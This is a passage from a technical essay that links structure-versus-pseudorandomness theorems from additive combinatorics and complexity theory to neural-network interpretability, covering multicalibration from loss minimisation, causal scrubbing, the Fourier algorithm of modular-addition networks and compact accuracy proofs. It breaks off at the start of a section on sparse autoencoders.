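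In *Quasipolynomial bounds on the inverse theorem for the Gowers U^{s+1}[N]-norm* (2024), Leng, Sah and Sawhney proved quasipolynomial bounds over the integers for all orders. Manners had previously proved doubly exponential bounds for the general case. The new theorem also gave the first improvement on Gowers's 2001 upper bound for the density of sets without progressions of five or more terms.

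The other main setting is the space of lists of n numbers modulo a prime p. Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao obtained polynomial bounds for the U³ norm in this setting. In September 2026 Milićević proved quasipolynomial bounds for the norm of every order k up to p. Peluse (2026) gave a shorter argument for the U⁴ norm, but with weaker bounds, in *Another proof of the U^4(F_p^n)-inverse theorem*. *General inverse theory for the U^4 norm* (2026) extends quantitative results for that norm to other finite groups.

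Milićević's history of the problem lists polynomial bounds for arbitrary bounded functions only for the U³ norm over such spaces. For higher-order norms, mathematicians have polynomial bounds for special functions. For example, if f is a polynomial phase of degree d and p > d, then a large U^d norm implies that f correlates with a phase of lower degree, and the correlation is at least polynomial in the norm. *Nearly-polynomial inverse theorem for the U^d norm in degree d+1* (2026) gives a slightly weaker bound for phases of degree d+1.

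The polynomial bound for degree d also follows from a theorem that Chen and Ye proved in November, in *Partition rank and analytic rank over finite field* (2026). Let T be a function of d vectors over a field with q elements that is linear in each vector. Each value of T corresponds to a point on the unit circle, and r is defined so that the average of these points is q⁻ʳ. If r is small, T takes some values noticeably more often than others, so it fails this test for randomness. Chen and Ye show that T is then exactly a sum of at most C·r products of functions of fewer vectors, where C depends only on d. For large enough fields, each step of their proof removes a number of products proportional to r and leaves a remainder with at most half the previous r. The energy argument for general structure theorems is similar, but here the remainder eventually disappears.

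### A product of two bits

The quadratic example has a counterpart in a very small network. Let a and b be independent bits, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half, and let c = ab. Then ac = b and bc = a, so both products average to zero. A linear probe, meaning a weighted sum fitted to predict some quantity, therefore can't use a and b to predict c any better than by always guessing 0, just as if c were a coin flip. If S contains only a, b and the constant 1, all of c is pseudorandom, even though a and b determine it. A layer with two ReLU neurons can compute c exactly, as ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1.

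An activation with coordinates (a, b, c), where c = ab, has the same means, variances and pairwise correlations as one with coordinates (a, b, c′), where c′ is a fresh coin flip. Any weighted sum of the coordinates therefore has the same mean and variance in both cases. But a neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(a + b + c − 1) outputs 2 if all three coordinates are +1 and 0 otherwise. It outputs 2 a quarter of the time with c and an eighth of the time with c′. Replacing c with a coin flip therefore lowers the neuron's average output from 0.5 to 0.25, and so does replacing c with its own average, 0. Measuring this neuron's output during such an ablation would reveal what the probe missed. How often language models use nonlinear features of this kind is an empirical question.

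Adding the product ab to S solves the problem for two bits. But with 1,000 bits there are 499,500 products of two and about 166 million products of three. The product of all 1,000 has zero correlation with any function of only 999 of the bits.

### What a counting lemma for networks would need

The theory of Gowers norms does not apply directly to trained networks, but it suggests what a counting lemma for networks would have to prove. Let an activation be s + r, where s is the structured part and r is the remainder, and let F be the function that the later layers compute from the activation, such as the probability of one next token. Under the lemma, removing r would hardly change the average of F over the inputs.

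If F is smooth enough, F(s + r) is approximately F(s) plus r·∇F(s), where the gradient ∇F(s) gives the sensitivity of F to each coordinate. The average of the second term is small if r has little correlation with the gradient. The gradient varies from input to input and depends on the later weights, so a test class chosen from the activations alone may well not contain it. The coordinates also have to be tested together, because a thousand correlations of 0.01 can add up to 10.

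The terms that contain r more than once cause a further difficulty. Suppose s = 0 and r is a coin flip with values +1 and −1, independent of everything else. No test can find structure in r, yet ReLU(s + r) averages 1/2, while ReLU(s) is 0. Progression counts avoid this problem because they are linear in the function at each position. A network version should therefore replace r with fresh noise of the same distribution rather than delete it. It would then need a proof that any remainder passing some manageable set of tests has nearly the same effect as fresh noise on every F that the later layers might compute. The U³ norm provides such a guarantee for four-term progressions, since its counting lemma holds whatever the other three functions are.

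Depth makes it harder to control both the size of the pseudorandom part's effect and the complexity of the tests. A ReLU layer with weight matrix W can enlarge the difference between two activations by at most the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. If that factor is 2 in each of 20 layers, the whole network can enlarge the difference by at most a factor of about a million. This worst-case bound may be adequate for a very small error, but it does not help with a pseudorandom part that is large from the start. For that part, the lemma has to show that cancellations persist through each nonlinear layer. The necessary tests may also become more complex with depth. If each layer could multiply pairs of coordinates, ten layers could produce products of 1,024 coordinates, and tests on smaller products might detect nothing. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is also structure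 that no efficient test can detect.

An inverse theorem for networks would also have to specify what kind of structure is in any remainder r that affects the output. The gradient is similar to Tao's dual function here. If removing r changes the average output through the first-order term, r correlates with the gradient by definition, but the gradient may be no easier to understand than the network. It could still be enough for bounding an error, as the dual function was for proving Szemerédi's theorem.

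## What a loss-minimising network leaves unpredicted in its data

A theorem shows that a network's training data, as opposed to its activations, can be split into a structured part and a pseudorandom part. The structured part is the function that the network computes. The pseudorandom part is whatever the network fails to predict, and smaller networks serve as the tests for pseudorandomness. The argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a task requires.

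### Simulating a function for a class of tests

Let g assign a number between 0 and 1 to every input x, such as the probability that an email is spam. Let F be a class of tests, meaning functions with values between −1 and 1, for example all those that circuits of a certain size can compute. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009) that for every g and every ε > 0 there is a simulator h, also with values between 0 and 1, such that

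- h combines on the order of 1/ε² functions from F,
- |E[f(x)·(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε for every f in F, where E denotes the average over the inputs.

This is the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. The remainder g − h is ε-pseudorandom with respect to F, however complicated g is. One proof removes one correlation at a time, as in the general structure theorem, by adding εf or −εf to h whenever some f in F still correlates with g − h by more than ε. The energy argument again allows at most 1/ε² steps, but by then h could be as large as 1/ε. The proof therefore clips h to the permitted range after every step and adds a term to the energy to show that the number of steps stays of order 1/ε².

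If g is the table of a graph and F consists of rectangles, the theorem gives the Frieze–Kannan lemma. It also implies a form of the dense model theorem, which grew out of work by Green, Tao and Ziegler. The dense model theorem extends results about dense sets of integers to dense subsets of sparse pseudorandom sets. An earlier proof of it gave a simulator with complexity exponential in 1/ε, while the new proof gives one with complexity polynomial in 1/ε.

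The simulator h need not be close to g. Suppose a coin flip sets g to 0 or 1 for each string of 100 bits. The constant h = 1/2 is then off by 1/2 on every input, but it almost certainly passes every test that a small circuit can compute, because these tests cannot separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low.

The simulator must be larger than the tests. For any size s, Trevisan and colleagues find a function g that no circuit of size s can predict much better than chance, but that a somewhat larger circuit computes exactly. If the tests include that larger circuit, g itself is a test, and every simulator of size s fails it badly.

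### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The same condition reappeared under the name multiaccuracy in research on the fairness of prediction algorithms, as Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) point out in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*. If f equals 1 on a group of people and 0 elsewhere, the condition bounds the difference between the average prediction and the average outcome in that group. The class F can contain many overlapping groups, such as all combinations of sex, race and income.

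Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced a stricter condition, multicalibration, in 2018. It requires the predictions to be right on average within each group even among inputs that receive the same prediction v:

|E[f(x)·(g(x) − h(x)) | h(x) = v]| ≤ ε,

with an exception for values of v that occur very rarely. For example, suppose every outcome is a coin flip, and a predictor assigns probability 0 to half of the inputs and probability 1 to the other half. If the only test is the whole population, the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate, because the average prediction and the average outcome are both 1/2. It is not multicalibrated, because half of the events to which it gave probability 1 do not happen.

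Multicalibration also has a form that looks more like graph regularity. One can divide the inputs into on the order of 1/ε cells so that, within every cell of reasonable size, no test in F can distinguish g from a constant. Casacuberta and colleagues use this to locate the unpredictable inputs when g takes only the values 0 and 1. If 30 per cent of the inputs in a cell have the value 1, then at least 60 per cent of the cell forms a "hardcore" set, on which no test in F predicts g much better than a coin flip would. Errors on half of that 60 per cent amount to 30 per cent of the cell, which is also the error rate of always guessing 0.

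*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) makes the link to graphs exact. Each input is a pair of vertices, and the outcome is whether an edge joins them. The tests are rectangles, and the predictor gives each pair the edge density between the two groups that contain its vertices.

| Condition on the predictor | Choice of test | Condition on the graph partition |
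|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | one test, all predictions pooled | Frieze–Kannan (weak) regularity |
| Multicalibration | one test, errors added up over the predicted values | intermediate regularity |
| Strict multicalibration | the worst test for each predicted value | Szemerédi regularity |

Intermediate regularity was new. An example related to the half-graph separates the last two rows. The inputs are pairs (a, b) of numbers from 1 to 100, the outcome is 1 when a ≥ b and 0 otherwise, and the prediction is a/100. Test k selects the pairs with a = k and b ≤ k, for which the outcome is always 1. It can detect errors only in the one per cent of inputs with prediction k/100, so no single test finds an error above 0.005 by the measure Dwork and colleagues use. Choosing the worst test separately for each prediction and adding the errors gives 0.33.

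For predictors in general, the gap between multicalibration and strict multicalibration is easy to close. With two possible outcomes and a small ε, rounding the predictions turns a multicalibration error of ε² into a strict multicalibration error of at most 4ε. But rounding merges cells, and a graph partition requires each cell to consist of all the pairs between two vertex groups, which a merged cell may not. The tower-type bounds of Szemerédi's lemma come from this extra requirement, so predictors that do not have to meet it avoid those bounds.

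### Why minimising the loss is enough

A procedure builds the simulator by searching for failed tests and correcting them one by one. Developers instead train networks by fixing a size and lowering the loss. The predictor with the lowest loss in a class can fail such tests. For example, logistic regression applies a fixed S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and its lowest-loss predictor may not even be calibrated over the whole population.

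Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, proved that this cannot happen to neural networks of most sizes. The data are pairs (x, y), where the label y is 0 or 1, and the loss of a network f is L(f) = E[(y − f(x))²]. Let OPT(n) be the lowest loss that networks with n ReLU neurons can approach, and suppose that f has n neurons and a loss of at most OPT(n) + ε. The tests are all networks c with k neurons that take x and f(x) as input and return a value between −1 and 1. Then for every α > 0, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n,

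|E[c(x, f(x))·(y − f(x))]| ≤ √(α + ε) for every test c.

This is a form of multicalibration because the tests take the prediction as an input. The theorem has a short proof. It holds for every distribution of the data, and f may be far from the true probabilities.

1. Let β be the correlation of c with the remainder y − f, and replace f with f + βc. The new loss is L(f) − 2β² + β²·E[c²], which is at most L(f) − β². Moving any value outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearer end of the range can only lower the loss further.
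2. The corrected predictor is itself a network. It needs n neurons to compute f, k to compute c, and two to enforce the range. Therefore OPT(n + k + 2) ≤ L(f) − β².
3. OPT(n) never increases with n and always lies between 0 and 1. Along a sequence of sizes that are k + 2 apart, it can drop by more than α from one size to the next at most 1/α times. There are k + 2 such sequences, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes have a drop of more than α over the next k + 2 neurons.
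4. At every other size, β² ≤ L(f) − OPT(n + k + 2) ≤ OPT(n) + ε − OPT(n + k + 2) ≤ α + ε.

Step 1 is the energy-decrement argument, with the loss as the energy of the remainder. Step 3 uses the same counting as the strong structure theorem, where the total energy limits how many rounds can lower it substantially. Unlike that theorem, this argument doesn't require carrying out the corrections. If a small network could still find a pattern in the remainder, a slightly larger network would have a clearly lower loss, and at most sizes no such improvement is possible.

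The proof uses only one property of neural networks, that adding a small network to a large one gives a network of about the combined size. Decision trees have this property too, but linear models do not. Błasiok and colleagues also extend the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss used to train language models.

### A numerical case

Suppose the tests are networks with k = 1,000 neurons and the loss of f is within ε = 0.002 of the best for its size. With α = 0.008, the bound on the correlation is √0.01 = 0.1, and there are at most 1,002/0.008 = 125,250 exceptional sizes. A developer who picks a size at random from 1 to 10,000,000 neurons has at most a 1.3 per cent chance of picking an exceptional one.

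A bound of 0.1 is weak, however. In a group that makes up 20 per cent of the inputs, the average prediction could differ from the average label by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would reduce the possible difference to 0.05, but with α = 0.00008 and ε = 0.00002 the theorem allows 12.5 million exceptional sizes, more than the whole range contains. Even a bound of 0.01 would not limit the difference in groups that make up less than one per cent of the inputs.

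Suppose the average prediction in the 20 per cent group is 0.3, the average label is 0.6, and a network with 1,000 neurons can recognise the group's members. The test that equals 1 on the group has a correlation of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 with the remainder. Some network with 1,002 more neurons must therefore have a loss at least 0.0036 lower. Adding 0.3 to every prediction in the group lowers the loss by 0.018, provided no prediction leaves the permitted range.

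Błasiok and colleagues show that a penalty on size removes the exceptions. A network that minimises L(f) + αn/(k + 2) over all sizes, where n is the number of neurons, always satisfies the bound. With α = 0.01 and k = 1,000, the penalty is about 0.00001 per neuron. The resulting network has at most 100,200 neurons, and no test correlates with the remainder by more than 0.1.

Nobody has shown that networks have so many exceptional sizes, but Błasiok and colleagues prove that a related class does. The class consists of functions that read only a limited number of input bits, and the label is the majority value of all the bits. Even the best predictor that reads 990 of 1,001 bits leaves a remainder that correlates by more than 0.033 with the majority of the 11 bits it ignores. Each additional bit lowers the loss a little, so some pattern remains at every size up to 990, and all of these sizes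 are exceptional at that tolerance. A theorem that guarantees fewer exceptional sizes for networks would have to use more than the fact that networks can be added together.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem concerns networks whose loss is nearly the lowest possible for their size. Gradient descent, which developers use to train networks, is not guaranteed to find such a network, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that optimisation automatically produces fairness. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), which pursues the same goal with tree models, similarly calls the result non-constructive and notes that it assumes the ability to optimise over an intractable class.

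Steps 1 and 2 hold for every network, however it was trained. If a small network finds a pattern in the remainder, adding that small network to the large one gives an explicit network with a lower loss. Błasiok and colleagues also cite a 2019 result of Kim, Ghorbani and Zou that retraining only the last layer with cross-entropy makes a network multiaccurate with respect to the activations feeding into that layer. This means that at the optimum, the remainder has zero correlation with each of those neurons, because otherwise changing that neuron's outgoing weight would lower the loss. Fitting a single layer is a convex problem, so gradient descent can get close to the optimum in practice.

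The tests also have to be much smaller than the network. A remainder that passes all of them may still follow a rule, as the output of a cryptographic generator does, and the theorem does not distinguish such a remainder from a random one. Larger tests can detect more of these rules, but the number of exceptional network sizes grows in proportion to the test size. Błasiok and colleagues give no guidance on choosing the test size k.

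The theorem's most important restriction for interpretability is that it refers only to the network's output. Two networks that compute the same function leave the same remainder, even if their internal mechanisms differ. For example, adding two identical neurons with opposite outgoing weights changes a network's activations but not its output or remainder, because the neurons' effects cancel. The structured part here is also the entire network, which is what interpretability researchers want to take apart. The unpredicted part of the data looks like noise to small networks, but this is not evidence that any part of an activation is noise.

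### Larger tests, more labels and whole passages of text

More recent work relaxes the requirement that the simulator be larger than the tests. Trevisan and colleagues fix the size s first and then choose the difficult function g to suit it. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) starts with g and then finds s. For every Boolean function g of n bits, there is some size s and a simulator of at most that size that no test of size s¹⁰⁰ can distinguish from g with an advantage of more than 0.1. The size depends on g, but the same upper bound holds for every g of n bits. Whenever a larger test distinguishes the simulator from g, the construction adds that test to the simulator and then allows even larger tests. The energy argument limits the number of rounds, but each round can raise the size to a high power, and in the paper's illustration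 the upper bound is n to the power 10³⁰⁰. The theorem does not show that minimising a loss would produce such a simulator.

Language models raise another difficulty because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens rather than two labels. Hu and Vadhan (2025) prove in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* that the computational complexity of multicalibration must grow exponentially with the number of labels, even with one very simple test. Roughly, a predicted distribution over many labels can take too many values to check each one separately. The paper also proves a weaker version whose complexity grows only polynomially with the number of labels. Its tests still receive the predicted probabilities but do not have to be satisfied separately for each possible prediction.

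*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the connection between loss and indistinguishability to generated text. It shows that if a language model approximately minimises the next-token loss, no recurrent network of bounded size can distinguish a window of k generated tokens from the training data. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time while updating an internal state, so it can detect patterns across the whole window, even though the loss scores one token at a time. The result does not require the loss to be zero.

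### Evidence from trained networks

One way to look for structure in what a trained network leaves unpredicted is to test whether a second model can forecast the network's errors. A predicted probability of 0.8 implies an expected squared loss of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The second model might estimate the loss on each input more accurately. According to *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025), its advantage over the network's implied estimate is at most twice the multicalibration error for a corresponding class of tests. So if the second model reliably identifies inputs where the network will do worse than its predictions imply, there is structure in what the network left unpredicted.

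Direct measurements are scarce. Several studies have found that large networks trained only to minimise a loss are often well calibrated overall, but tests of overall calibration use only the prediction, not the input. In 2023 Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. However, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou improved image classifiers' performance on demographic subgroups by enforcing multiaccuracy, so those classifiers had left patterns in their remainders that fairly simple tests could find.

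## Small networks in which the remainder can be deleted or bounded

For a few small networks, researchers understand the mechanism well enough to check whether the remainder matters. They can replace the remainder and measure how the network's behaviour changes, or leave it in place and prove a limit on the damage it could do.

### What to put in place of the remainder

Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see what changes, and the result depends on the replacement. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by a group that works on AI safety, compares three kinds:

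- Zero ablation sets a component's activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over the dataset.
- Resampling ablation uses the activation that the component produces on another, randomly chosen input.

Zero ablation assumes that the later layers work normally when the component's output is zero. Mean ablation assumes that they depend on its average output but not on how that output varies. Resampling lets them depend on the whole distribution of outputs and assumes only that it doesn't matter which output goes with which input. Redwood Research prefers resampling because the other two can give the later layers activations that never occur in normal operation, so they test a slightly different network.

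In the earlier example, where a coin-flip remainder passes through a ReLU, zero ablation and mean ablation both change the average output, but resampling preserves it.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing extends resampling to a complete hypothesis about a mechanism. The hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of what the network supposedly computes, and a map between the two. In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers and must determine whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. If so, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, and C's activation can be replaced with its activation on any input.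 The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted replacements together, using randomly chosen inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the average loss should hardly change.

Redwood Research's method splits each activation into the part the hypothesis names and a remainder, which it treats as exchangeable noise. Redwood does not describe this split in terms of pseudorandomness. Among inputs that agree on the named features, the remainder from one input should work as well as the remainder from any other. The method tests this only by measuring the network's average loss.

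Few hypotheses passed the test completely. Scores were measured on a scale where 100 per cent is the original loss and 0 per cent is the loss with shuffled labels. Versions of an account of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced scored between 72 and 88 per cent, and the most detailed version scored lowest. The team also tested a simple account of induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. That account scored 35 per cent. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised the score to 86 per cent, so the heads used some information that the first account had treated as noise.

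The score can also be too high. Suppose two interference terms always have the same value and each has variance 1. Their sum has variance 4, but if scrubbing takes them from different inputs, the variance is only 2. If this variance harms the network, scrubbing makes an incomplete hypothesis look better than it is. A few months after publication, one of the researchers admitted they were unsure what the percentages meant. Buck Shlegeris, another co-author, later judged that the post's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field. But in the same discussion, another researcher reported that explanations of modular arithmetic networks had "held up quite well" under causal scrubbing.

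### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 50 + 100 is 37 modulo 113. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on this task, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised the training pairs but got most of the others wrong. It answered nearly all of those correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

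The trained network uses the same waves that mathematicians use to count three-term progressions. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The wave's value at x is the point (cos(wx), sin(wx)) on the unit circle. With one frequency, the algorithm has three steps.

1. The embedding, a matrix that turns each input number into a vector, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the neurons compute the point for the sum:
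 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the score
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).

Step 3 needs only a weighted sum of the two numbers from step 2, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer. The network needs no separate step to wrap around, since adding 113 to a + b moves the point around the circle a whole number of times, back to where it started.

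A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 14, the wrong answer 45 to the sum 50 + 100 scores 0.998 even though it is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network therefore added the scores for five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer 45 only about 1.4.

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. To test the other 5 per cent, Nanda and colleagues wrote the scores as a sum of waves in a and b and deleted every wave outside the key frequencies. The loss fell by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. In the opposite test, they removed from the neurons' activations the ten directions that the output weights map to sines and cosines of the key frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a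 network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

The second result is more impressive. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means a probability of about 0.9999998 for the correct answer, so the improvement from deleting the remainder has no practical importance. At this scale, even the type of ablation noticeably affects the loss. Ablating the connection that bypasses the neurons raised the loss to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zero ablation and 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with mean ablation, though neither changed the accuracy.

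Deleting the remainder earlier in training would have had a very different effect. A memorised table of answers should be spread over many frequencies, so it can look like noise in a test with single waves. In the first 1,400 passes the network relied on memorisation and did not use the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 it built up the Fourier algorithm, and then weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes what was left of the memorised solution as "noise" that hampered the general algorithm until it was removed. The memorised solution therefore supplied the right answers on the training pairs while interfering with them on other pairs.

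### One algorithm or several

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the 2023 explanation established what the neurons compute in step 2 but not how they compute it. Zhong and colleagues had described the neuron layer of a related network by listing its output for every input, but such a list explains little because it records the layer's behaviour without shortening it.

Zhong and colleagues also found a second algorithm. In a "clock" network, the attention layer produces the point for a + b, as above. In a "pizza" network, it produces the midpoint between the points for a and b, and the distance of this midpoint from the centre depends on a − b. Changing the training settings could produce either algorithm, or both in one network. Other researchers found that some networks with a single layer of neurons and no trained embedding used every available frequency rather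 than just a handful. For the modulus 113, that would be 56 frequencies.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock, pizza and attention-free networks all use versions of one algorithm. Each neuron in the first layer follows a wave of one frequency and is active only on part of the circle. If the points are renumbered so that every frequency equals 1, neurons from the different networks look alike. A neuron's activity narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and combining several frequencies singles out the correct one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its positions in cycles of length 7 and 13. The networks do something similar even when their frequencies do not divide the modulus.

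A theorem in the paper estimates how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network adds m waves with equal weights and randomly chosen frequencies, and let n be the modulus. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other answer by more than δm. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. For a modulus of one million, 13 are enough.

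McCracken and colleagues tested the account on networks with one to four layers. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually left the accuracy intact, although the later layers of transformers needed waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b. They found that adding a layer or a trained embedding makes a network switch from using all frequencies to using a few, but they do not know why. Their common algorithm deliberately leaves out the details that distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, so it is less specific than the explanations it unifies.

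Researchers have since found waves in other kinds of network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in networks that read their input step by step. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the products from step 2 in an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a transformer trained on a more complex arithmetic task and shows a neuron that matches a theoretical prediction for frequency 11 almost perfectly. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theory of how training produces such waves from random starting weights.

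Modular addition is an unusually favourable case. The symmetry of the task suggests in advance which structured objects to look for, and a researcher can test every possible input. Neither is true of most of what a language model does.

### From an explanation to a proven bound

Ablation gives a measurement but no guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small networks to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

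The head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. The matrix of attention scores for all pairs of numbers is almost rank one, which means it is almost the product of a single column and a single row. Its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is about 7,800, and the next is about 13.

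Each proof combines a general theorem with a computation. The theorem is that, for every network of this design, a particular program, given the weights, returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the program on one network gives the bound for that network, and the number of operations this takes measures the length of the proof. A program that always returns 0 would satisfy the theorem, but its bound would be useless. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, but this soon takes too much computation as inputs get longer.

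An explanation makes shorter proofs possible. Because attention takes a weighted average, proving that the network gets a sequence right only requires checking the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers and allowing for the worst order. Even shorter proofs use the fact that numbers well below the maximum receive little attention. They assume that these numbers do as much harm as possible and check whether the network still gives the correct answer. Others replace the attention table with its rank-one approximation and add a bound on the error.

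| Proof by Gross and colleagues | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use low-rank approximations for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Also bound their errors without multiplying the matrices | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

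The direct path carries the last input number to the output without going through the attention head. The last two proofs reduce computation only slightly in a network this small, but the computation needed for the parts they simplify grows more slowly with the network's size.

The bounds also help in judging the explanation. Among proofs of the same type that used the rank-one approximation, Gross and colleagues obtained better bounds for networks whose attention tables were closer to rank one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to networks trained on generalisations of modular addition. Its explanation gave good bounds for a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks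 for which the proof failed did not fit the explanation. The paper also found that earlier accounts had missed much of the internal structure of such networks.

### Why small errors multiply in a proof

The attention table is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the one or two largest components from each, and what remained looked like noise. In the network they examined most closely, the product of these four remainders changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the error is fairly harmless.

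But computing 1.85 requires multiplying the four matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. Multiplying their largest singular values instead gives a bound of about 43. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is quicker to compute, but multiplying these square roots gives a bound of 2,732. A more careful method that still multiplies some of the matrices gives 5.67, and a version that multiplies none gives 97. Switching to the last version for the attention scores lowered the network's proven accuracy from 64 to 29 per cent.

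The bounds grow because they assume that every matrix receives the vector it stretches most. A large square matrix of independent random entries stretches a typical vector by only about half its maximum factor. With four such matrices the worst-case bound is about 16 times too high, and each further matrix doubles the gap. The errors in a real network probably do not line up this closely with the directions each matrix stretches most, but a proof has to show that. If a mechanism prevents them from lining up, explaining it can supply this step of the proof. If they fail to line up only because random directions rarely do, there may be no argument shorter than multiplying the matrices. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is often so, and they call such errors structureless.

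The remainder in their own example did have some structure, though, which appeared in the product of the four matrices rather than in their individual entries. The entries had a nearly normal distribution, but when the team replaced them with random values from the same distribution and multiplied the results, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. The errors were larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that training left these larger errors in place because a large maximum is usually further ahead of the second-largest number, so a small error is less likely to change the answer.

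### Worst case or average case

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which gives the unexplained parts whatever values do the most harm. Ordinary ablation measures the average effect of one particular replacement, so the two can lead to very different conclusions about the same network. For example, deleting the part of the attention scores that depends on position left the average accuracy at 99.9 per cent, but a proof that does not check every order has to allow for the worst effect this part could have.

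An average over random inputs can miss rare failures. If the remainder causes an error on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has only a 1 per cent chance of including such a case. A proof covers every input, but a guarantee of 28 per cent accuracy is not much use for a network that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and it does not settle whether the explanation is wrong or the noise is harmless. Neither method is a counting lemma, which would prove that the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case estimates, and ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes an explanation of that kind for the same network.

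Another suggestion is to change the network so that small remainders cannot matter. Developers could add random noise of a known size to every neuron or to the residual stream, during both training and use. They would also have to limit the size of the activations, because otherwise the network could make its signals much larger than the noise. Every real mechanism would then have to work above the noise level, and researchers could ignore anything far below it.

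Suppose each coordinate of an activation receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the remainder has length 0.01σ. Removing the remainder changes the probability of any event in the later layers by at most 0.004, however complicated those layers are, because they receive only the noisy activation. If researchers remove a remainder of this size at each of 20 layers, the errors add, so the total change is at most 0.08.

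The guarantee depends on the length of the whole remainder, not the size of each coordinate. A remainder of 0.1σ in each of 10,000 coordinates has length 10σ, and a neuron that adds up the coordinates with the right signs can detect it easily. Remainders with a larger total length would therefore still need an explanation or a test. The guarantee also applies only to a network that runs with the noise, and adding noise to an existing network creates a different network. Redwood Research makes the same objection to zero and mean ablation.

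## Sparse autoencoders and the activation they fail to reconstruct

Researchers rarely know a language model's mechanism well enough to subtract it and test what is left, as they did for modular addition. They often start instead with a sparse autoencoder, which splits each activation x into a reconstruction x̂ and a remainder r = x − x̂.

### The equations and the loss

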